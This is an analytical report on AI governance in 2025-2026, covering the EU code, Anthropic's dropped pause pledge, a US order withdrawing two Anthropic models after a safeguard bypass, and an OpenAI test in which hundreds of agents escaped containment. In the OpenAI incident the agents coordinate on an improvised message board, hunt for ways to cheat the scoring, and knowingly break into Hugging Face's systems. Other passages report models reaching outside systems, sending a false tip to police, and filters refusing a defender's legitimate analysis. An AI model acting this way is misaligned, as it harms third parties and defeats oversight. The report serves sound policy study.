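On 10 July 2025, the European Commission published the AI Act's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which independent experts wrote. Its safety and security chapter deals with the systemic risks of the most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

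The chapter's rules on when to stop go further than those in the American laws. A signatory promises to continue developing, selling or using a model only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the signatory must act before continuing, for example by keeping the model off the market, restricting it, withdrawing it or recalling it. The promise covers development and use, so it could require a company to halt training or stop its own staff from running a model. But the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the chapter does not separately require a tested means of shutdown.

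| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law in force | Law, effective 1 January 2027 | Law, effective 1 January 2027; plans and audits from 2028 | Voluntary code |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Required outside check | None | None | Annual audit of compliance | Outside evaluation of models, with exceptions |

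The code's shorter deadlines include five days for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, even if no one is hurt. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would be much easier to classify as reportable under this rule than it was in California, if it involved a model the code covers.

A company that signs the code can rely on it to show that it complies with the AI Act, while a company that doesn't sign must show compliance in some other way. Breaking a promise in the code is not itself an offence, but it weakens the company's evidence that it has met the act's binding duty to reduce systemic risks. When the Commission sets a fine for breaching that duty, it must take the company's commitments under the code into account. Signatories send their full plans, and any changes, to the Commission's AI Office within five business days. The public may see only a summary, whereas SB 53 requires companies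 to publish the plan itself, with redactions.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind their abilities. This was one of the clearest voluntary promises to stop that any developer had made. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Instead, it committed to publishing regular reports on the risks of its models and a roadmap of safety goals.

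Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training while competitors continued. The company argued that a pause by one careful developer could let less careful ones set the pace. It also said that tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that no company could build some of the strongest safeguards alone.

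Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm. A developer also gives up little by promising to pause when nobody else is close behind, so an exception for close competition removes the promise when it would have made the most difference. Anthropic's argument about careless rivals may still be right, but it applied just as well in 2023, when the company made the pledge.

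SB 53 was in force by then, but it could have done very little to hold Anthropic to its pledge to pause. In December 2025 Anthropic had published a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the California law, and had described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The pledge was therefore probably never part of the plan that SB 53 enforces. Even if it had been, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing the new text with a justification, and it gave its reasons when it announced the change.

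If Anthropic had formally kept the pledge but continued training despite it, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty under SB 53. The law forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, including statements outside the official plan. It does not penalize a company for openly weakening its policy. It may even encourage companies to keep their firmest promises out of the official plan, though nothing suggests that this was why Anthropic dropped the pledge.

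A legislature could make such a retreat harder by requiring notice before a plan changes, or by holding a company to the old plan for models it has already trained. EU rules provide a partial check. Because Anthropic had signed the EU code, it was still committed after February 2026 to going ahead only when it judged the systemic risks acceptable. It can rewrite its criteria or leave the code, but the AI Act would still require it to reduce those risks, and the Commission can reject criteria it considers too weak to meet that duty.

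## June 2026: a US government order takes two Anthropic models offline

On 12 June 2026, the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone that evening. The department lifted the order 18 days later. No American AI law provided for such an order. The department relied on export control law, which it had previously applied to AI mainly by restricting chip sales.

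### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strict safeguards and was available to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use Anthropic's models to find software flaws before attackers do.

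Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and told the company. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day and added that other companies' models worried him too.

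On Friday the administration told Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the models, and a series of calls failed to settle the matter. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and both models were offline by 10 pm. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

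Accounts of the notice differ, partly because people have confused the order with the evidence for it. The order was in writing, but Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the flaw to it verbally.

Sources also disagree about the 90-minute deadline. The law firm HSF Kramer and Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) both write that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the order. Herrera and Nolan write that the 90 minutes came before the letter, as the deadline for fixing the flaw or withdrawing the models. Their version is probably right, because they spoke to people on several sides and because Anthropic says the order took effect immediately, which would rule out a grace period.

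A White House official told Politico that the administration turned to export controls only after spending hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate, according to Bracy in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that before the warning, the government had given no sign that it considered Fable 5 a security threat. Both accounts could be true if those hours all fell on that Friday.

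### The dispute over the flaw

David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said the flaw allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put its product ahead of safety. Anthropic said the technique had uncovered a few minor weaknesses that other public models could also find. Both accounts appear in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

On 12 June, Anthropic mentioned only the discovery of minor weaknesses. On 30 June, it acknowledged that Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit one of them. It added that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5.

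Those were Anthropic's own tests, and the company had much to gain from the result. But the claim was specific enough for others to check, and about 80 security executives and experts supported the company in an open letter. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". He named the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the office that assesses models. According to Anthropic, researchers from the centre tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Unless the government had secret evidence, the flaw looks like a weak reason to withdraw a model.

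Amazon's finding is an even weaker reason to withdraw Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards by design. Concern about foreign access fits the order better. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would obtain the models. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the administration had approved for Mythos access. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, so Amazon's finding may have triggered a measure that some officials already wanted.

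### Why a ban on foreigners stopped everyone

Under the order, Anthropic could have kept running the models for American customers. But the ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough.

Business customers make the sorting harder still. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that companies build models into internal tools and automated agents, through which foreign staff can reach a model indirectly. If a Canadian analyst at an American bank uses Fable 5 through the bank's own software, Anthropic can see that the request came from the bank but not that a Canadian typed it, even if Anthropic checked passports when the bank opened its account.

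Stopping the models altogether was much easier. Anthropic withdrew them and asked Amazon's cloud service to revoke access in every region, according to The Indian Express' *You might not be able to use Anthropic’s Fable 5. Here’s why*. This took less than five hours from the letter's arrival, including time presumably spent deciding what to do. The company's other models kept running. These steps would not have stopped an open-weight model.

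Anthropic had an effective way to shut off a whole model but no way to block users by nationality. The EU requires algorithmic trading firms to record who is behind each trading order for much the same reason. An AI provider could keep comparable records, but it would have to start before any government order arrived, and nationality is sensitive information to collect from millions of people. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the episode to say that it may collect this information.

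Officials could also have chosen a category that Anthropic could easily check, such as the customer's organisation. A source close to the company told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company a few weeks earlier, when the government asked. Lutnick took roughly this approach when he eased the order on 26 June. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), his second letter let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Sorting by organisation would not have helped Fable 5's public users, though, and the officials who demanded that Anthropic fix or withdraw the models may not have minded that the ban cut off everyone.

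### The legal basis

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian technology that could threaten national security. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security does this through the Export Administration Regulations. Bloomberg published Lutnick's first letter on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* uses the text to reconstruct the argument behind it.

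The letter cited a section of the act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It was an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export and takes effect without the public consultation that a general rule requires. The bureau has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The regulation cited in the letter concerns military intelligence users in a short list of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter covered foreigners from all countries.

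The "deemed export" rule extended the ban to people inside the United States. It counts releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there as exporting it to that person's country. If a French engineer on a work visa opens a controlled model's weights in San Francisco, the law treats that as an export to France. Permanent residents do not count as foreign.

The remaining question is what an ordinary user receives. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things the government might be controlling.

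| Supposed export | Argument for control | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | They are the technology itself | Users of a hosted model never receive them |
| Dangerous answers | They could be information needed to develop or use controlled hacking tools | The letter restricted the models and did not mention particular answers |
| Any use of the model | Rivals can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers | Existing rules treat cloud computing as a service, which they do not control |

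The government needed the third theory to justify a ban on all foreign use, but that theory is the hardest to defend. The *Harvard Law Review* essay notes that the bureau explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing about how the technology works. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Distillation, or training a rival model on Fable 5's answers, seems comparable because it is laborious and yields an imitation.

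In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover such use. The inference is reasonable, though legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power they think an agency already has. Rozenshtein still considers the order's legal basis plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

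Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff lost access, sued on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the order. Once the order was lifted, a court may have had much less reason to decide the case.

### Effects on customers, security work and European opinion

Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. But the model had been public for only three days, too short for most businesses to depend on it, and customers could switch to the older Opus 4.8. This limited the damage. The companies most exposed were probably those whose software moved automatically to Anthropic's newest model. The law firm Spencer Fane advises customers to rewrite their contracts, because an 18-day suspension is longer than the outages that service credits cover but shorter than those that justify ending an agreement.

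The security experts who signed the open letter objected that the order had taken the best models away from the people who repair software. They argued that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws, but not uniquely so, and that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. If they were right, attackers lost little because they could use other models, while defenders in the Glasswing programme lost the version with the fewest restrictions. Axios also reported that the shutdown had set back the cyber capabilities of American allies.

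European politicians mostly saw the shutdown as a warning about depending on foreign technology. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a nation relying on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, said that British researchers, companies and hospitals had lost a model they were testing or studying. Earlier in June, before the order, the European Commission had proposed a package to strengthen Europe's own chips, cloud services and AI, and the shutdown gave its supporters a good example. Bracy also cites reporting by Wired that dozens of European governments, companies and other organisations were leaving American technology suppliers, or planning to, because they feared a "kill switch".

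### The terms of the lifting

Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter and said it blocked the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless programming requests than the old one did.

In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, to work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and to report malicious activity, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. The company separately promised to let government officials test its most capable new models before release.

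These undertakings are harder to abandon than an ordinary voluntary pledge. No statute requires them, but Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke them or if "circumstances change". Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick's letter set no criteria for reimposing the requirement and gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The detailed terms of the undertakings are not public, so outsiders cannot judge whether the company is keeping them.

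### A voluntary review with a threat behind it

On 2 June, ten days before the shutdown, President Trump signed an executive order called Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security. It directed federal agencies to set up a voluntary programme in which developers give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before release. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". The order states that it does not create any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit requirement.

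The action against Anthropic made it riskier for a developer to stay out of the voluntary programme. When a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could make the next company come forward, he replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they did not follow the executive order's process. With that threat behind it, the programme is voluntary mostly in a formal sense. Taking part was no guarantee against such action either. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

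OpenAI faced a milder government intervention later in June. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced* that the White House asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of approved partners. OpenAI complied but said this should not become the long-term default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not mind extensive testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

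### Speed, standards and the power to stop a model

There is a serious case for letting officials act within hours. If a flaw really did give the public the hacking skills of Mythos 5, attackers could exploit it the same day, and an order delayed by a hearing or public consultation would come too late. An "is informed" letter avoids that delay. Kessler said the letter did not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

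Rozenshtein objects that the letter applied no standard. The technical facts were in dispute, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. The administration was also already fighting Anthropic in court. The company had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had blacklisted it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. None of this proves that the order was a reprisal, but without a published test for when a model is too dangerous, officials could not easily show that they would have treated a friendlier company the same way. Rozenshtein concludes that if the government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress has to set standards and a procedure.

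Four House members, two from each party, pressed the same point in a letter to Lutnick on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked twelve questions, including whether other public models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and what would persuade the department to lift the order. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argued that such opacity conflicts with the rule of law and that almost nobody had expected export controls to be used this way.

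Urgency can justify acting before a hearing, but it does not justify never holding one. California's rules on driverless cars let the state suspend a permit at once in an emergency, and the company can then demand a hearing within 21 days. Counted from 12 June, that would have been 3 July, after Lutnick had already lifted the order. Negotiation was therefore at least as quick in this case. It also left Anthropic dependent on the goodwill of the officials who had issued the order. (The AI Kill Switch Act, still a bill, deals with appeal and review in its own way.)

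Only days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in an essay on AI policy that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a frontier model if an outside assessment found unacceptable risks. He also wanted safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The June order came with neither a published outside assessment nor such safeguards, so his complaint about it was consistent with his proposal.

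Amodei's proposal still needs a way to decide which risks are unacceptable. Anthropic has begun drafting a scale for jailbreaks, the techniques that get around a model's safeguards, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each technique on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily people can find it. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's finding would score very low on the first criterion. A regulator might reasonably hesitate to adopt a scale written by the companies it would restrain, but in June 2026 the government had no published scale of its own.

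## Summer 2026: containment failures in testing and the political response

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that agents it was testing had attacked Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. Two days later, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The sponsor's draft is dated 13 July, before either company had said anything in public about the attack, which suggests that the breach did not prompt the bill.

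### The breach of Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which a model must break into software and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to keep the agents off the open internet. The company had switched off the filters that stop its public products from helping hackers, to measure what the models could do without them. Agents running an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

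According to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, agents in earlier training runs had reached the internet without permission by 26 May, and an internal team noticed at about that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff investigated and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, which the security team then took offline and repaired. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

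The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, after about 17,600 recorded actions, according to the blogger Dubach's summary of the company's timeline. Many of the agents' runs had already ended on 12 July, and outside investigators could not establish why. OpenAI did nothing to stop the attack while it was happening because it did not know about it.

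Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the intrusion public on 16 July. The company reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but found no tampering with the public models it hosts. It knew the attacker was an autonomous AI system, but not whose, and it notified law enforcement. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) says the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets apparently connected with the tests.

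OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. By then OpenAI's agents had begun attacking the company's internal network, where they gained administrator access to a research cluster. This set off an alert on 19 July, and the two companies matched their evidence the next day. OpenAI (2026) announced the connection on 21 July, ten days after the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, and credited Hugging Face with stopping the activity there.

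OpenAI then had to shut down its own model. It began stopping the tests on 19 July and reported that all work with that family of models had been shut down by 23 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and inference related to the main model and its derivatives, and on 29 July it shut down one more version, which had been running with little traffic. OpenAI had full control of its machines and strong reasons to hurry, but it still needed about ten days to find and stop every version it was looking for.

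When Hugging Face, the victim, asked other companies' hosted models to analyse the attack, safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender studying malicious commands from an attacker writing them. Hugging Face instead ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines.

### What the investigations found

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, work at its offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to isolate these agents from one another as well as from the internet. Both kinds of containment failed, and the failure to isolate the agents from one another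 made the other failure much worse, because an agent that found a way forward could tell hundreds of others.

Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents rarely gave up, and looked for ways to cheat.

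The two investigations differ somewhat on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. In July, OpenAI said the agents were trying to get the test's solutions. METR concluded that they could already produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked, because they wrongly believed it would check how they had obtained the answers. In August, OpenAI moved partway towards METR's view. Some agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and went ahead anyway, while others refused to join.

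METR's inquiry was more independent than an internal review but had clear limits. OpenAI set its scope and could redact non-public information. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to read them, though they describe the agents as often unreliable. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions.

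The May escapes and OpenAI's handling of the warnings were outside METR's scope. The evidence on those points comes mainly from OpenAI, which hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings. This evidence is fairly credible because it embarrasses OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises it as showing that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that models were breaking out of their test environments.

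OpenAI's most damaging admission is that it ran the ExploitGym tests without the automated monitors it already used elsewhere. These monitors read a model's written reasoning and flag dangerous plans, and they covered many of the company's training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents. OpenAI says the monitoring system it had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI made that estimate with hindsight, and an alert helps only if somebody acts on it, which the staff on call in June had not done.

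### Other escapes from tests

Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorised access to the production systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency reported that the misconfigured tests dated back to April. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) treat the two companies' incidents as raising the same legal questions.

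| Incident | Test or deployment | What the models reached | Delay before public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, May | Training | The internet, including accounts of Hugging Face users | More than two months |
| OpenAI agents, July | Test of hacking skill | Hugging Face's production servers and a few accounts on other services | 5 days by Hugging Face, 10 by OpenAI |
| Anthropic models, from April | Tests of hacking skill | Production systems of three organisations | Up to about three months |

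These incidents all began with models in training or under test, not with a member of the public using a released product. Developers often remove safeguards on purpose at those stages, so preventing harm depended mostly on containment. The delay was shortest for the one incident that the victim discovered and announced first.

More reports followed in the autumn. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* refers to OpenAI agents that "hacked government websites", though the Associated Press wrote only that they had probed them. Engadget also reports that Anthropic's models tried to access government sites in October and that one sent a false homicide tip to police in Philadelphia. The false tip differs from a breach because a model can send a message through a channel it has permission to use. A barrier around the test network would prevent that only if it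 also blocked ordinary outgoing messages.

### Whether any law required containment

The American AI laws in force in July 2026 set no standard for containing a model during training or testing. California's SB 53 covers internal use, but only through plans that developers write themselves. The EU's AI Act requires providers that put a model on the market to reduce systemic risks, so it is doubtful whether this duty covered a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. A private AI laboratory was in much the same position as a private biology laboratory in 1976, which could follow or ignore the National Institutes of Health's containment rules.

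The main American law against breaking into computers is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which prohibits unauthorised access and lets some victims sue. Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) explains that the statute requires intent, and reports law firms' view that no court has decided how to establish intent when a program rather than a person causes the intrusion. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted the agents to attack Hugging Face, and although the agents' reasoning shows something like intent, an agent cannot be a defendant.

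Schneier, a security researcher, asks why prosecutors should not charge OpenAI anyway, and compares the breach with the Morris worm, another experiment that got out of the laboratory. Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program in 1988 that disabled thousands of computers, and a jury convicted him under the CFAA. The appeals court held that prosecutors had to show he meant to access the computers, but not that he meant to damage them. The comparison is weaker than it looks because Morris wrote his program to enter other people's machines and put it on the network himself, whereas OpenAI was trying, however badly, to keep its agents off the network.

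A ruling in early August made the legal position a little clearer for ordinary products. Amazon had sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over agents that act for users on Amazon's website. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the appeals court treated the user who gave the agent its task, rather than Perplexity, as the one who "accessed" Amazon's computers. That reasoning protects OpenAI less, because OpenAI both built the agents in its tests and set their tasks. But unlike OpenAI's agents, the agents the court considered did what their users asked.

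British law may have a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* notes that Britain's computer misuse statute dates from 1990 and questions whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that causes such harm should be an offence. That offence would come close to a containment duty, because a developer could avoid committing it only by taking reasonable care to contain the system.

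Negligence law already requires reasonable care. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* argues that OpenAI's decision to disable safeguards and run the models in an inadequate enclosure begins to look like a failure to take such care, particularly since the harm fell on a company that had no part in the test. OpenAI's own reports would help a plaintiff because they show that agents had escaped in May, which made another escape foreseeable, and that the company had monitors it did not switch on. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the court held tugs liable for lacking working radios. The monitors are the comparable precaution here, and OpenAI was already running them elsewhere in the company.

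Hugging Face, however, had little interest in a lawsuit. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Negligence does not require malicious intent, but a company that wants to keep working with OpenAI may still prefer not to sue.

### The FTC and the states

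The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, was the main federal agency to act. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported on 30 September that the FTC was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *Scoop* (Curi, 2026) reported on 15 October that the agency had issued subpoenas, and *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the agency had confirmed this.

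According to Engadget, the FTC wants documents about security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and content about privacy policies, and it plans to seek testimony from senior executives. The request for marketing materials suggests the agency is comparing what the companies told the public with what they did. If so, a developer that had promised nothing about its tests would be harder to pursue, even if its containment was worse.

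Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, also under consumer protection law, and California filed its own suit in November. These actions all use general statutes to address a problem that the AI laws left to the companies. Any court remedy or settlement would bind only the company concerned.

### What OpenAI imposed on itself

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, for the latest models it planned to release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Axios. The company also held back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in late September, after disclosing that its agents had probed government websites.

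The new containment rules are more specific than anything in the laws. OpenAI says it is moving workloads that run model-written code into more isolated sandboxes and has built network controls intended to prevent any single broken barrier from giving a model internet access. The company now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training and testing where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses software tools. For models in the class of Astra, its next flagship, the requirement extends to all tool use, internal or external.

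OpenAI also now expects on-call staff to pause any activity that sets off its most severe alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the default from June, when the test kept running because nobody saw a reason to stop it. Such a rule might have saved Knight Capital much of its trading loss. OpenAI eventually aims to have severe alerts trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person.

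OpenAI can relax these internal rules when they become burdensome. It has already said the work added significant cost and delay to its research. Putting the 30-minute rule in its SB 53 plan would bind OpenAI only until it changed the plan.

In September, OpenAI proposed that developers make a safety case before frontier training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Britain has required one for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Requiring it before training makes sense because the May escapes happened during training, so a review before release would have come too late. In the British system, a regulator can also reject a safety case. Without a similar outside reviewer, AI developers would approve their own safety cases, as they do their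 other plans.

METR wants independent investigators to examine the causes of serious incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. They would ask, for example, whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR accepts that a full inquiry could take months. The National Transportation Safety Board has played this independent role for American railways for decades, and it does not need a railway's permission to visit an accident site.

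### Did the breach produce the AI Kill Switch Act?

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) notes that it came days after a model "went rogue". Lieu said the incident showed the need for mandatory safeguards, according to an article reproduced in his office's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

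The draft on Lieu's website, U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), has a different date, with "July 13, 2026 (1:07 p.m.)" stamped on every page and the same date in the file name in the footer. On that day Hugging Face was still removing the agents from its systems, and OpenAI did not connect them with its own tests until a week later. The drafters could have been responding to the breach only if someone at Hugging Face had told them about an unexplained attack almost as it happened, and nothing suggests that anyone did.

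The text also suggests that the draft was not written in response to the escape. Its definition of a covered incident excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", which would be an odd choice in a response to an escape from a test. Lieu's office posted the 13 July version after the breach became public, so the bill does not seem to have been redrafted in the ten days before its introduction.

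California's legislature had passed a shutdown duty in SB 1047 two years before this bill. The bill's draft calls its range of measures, from throttling to shutdown, a "graduated deployment-corrections framework". *Deployment corrections*, a 2023 paper by O'Brien, Ee and Williams, contains a very similar list. The shared wording is good evidence that the drafters drew on that paper or on work that followed it. Moran had introduced a bill in June on reporting AI incidents, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), and the new bill also contains a reporting duty.

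The export control order against Anthropic is a more plausible trigger, since it came a month before the draft. When Lieu introduced the bill, he cited the order and the White House's restrictions on OpenAI. He said he wanted the government to have "clear authority and process" to shut down dangerous models, and critics had found process lacking in June. But the reasons he gave that day are weak evidence of when he had the idea, and he may have been working on the bill before June.

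In Kingdon's terms, the bill was a ready solution, and the breach was the problem that drew attention to it. The breach may not have changed the bill's timing much, since the draft was complete on 13 July and could well have come out that month anyway. Its clearest effect was on how the press and the sponsors presented the bill. The advocacy groups ControlAI, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the AI Policy Network and the Alliance for Secure AI were also ready, and all supported the bill at its introduction. Congress likewise already had bills before it when the Chatsworth rail collision happened, but that crash probably made the final law stricter, while the AI Kill Switch Act shows no comparable change.

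The name was awkward for the administration. Politico cites a Reuters report from the day before the introduction, which said that the June restrictions had prompted talk of a "kill switch" on American technology and that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back against it.

### Later bills and public opinion

The Frontier Act, a bill on audits and government oversight of AI developers, reached the House on the same day as the AI Kill Switch Act. Its main sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, had unveiled their plan some weeks before the breach, so the two bills have similar histories.

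The breach more likely inspired the Stop Rogue AI Act. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced the bill on 9 September and cited Hugging Face as an example of how AI systems can launch attacks without humans noticing, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop guidelines for finding, tracking and monitoring AI agents. This fits the failure in July, when OpenAI took more than a week to notice what its agents were doing. In the Senate, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were revising an AI bill that they had first introduced in 2023.

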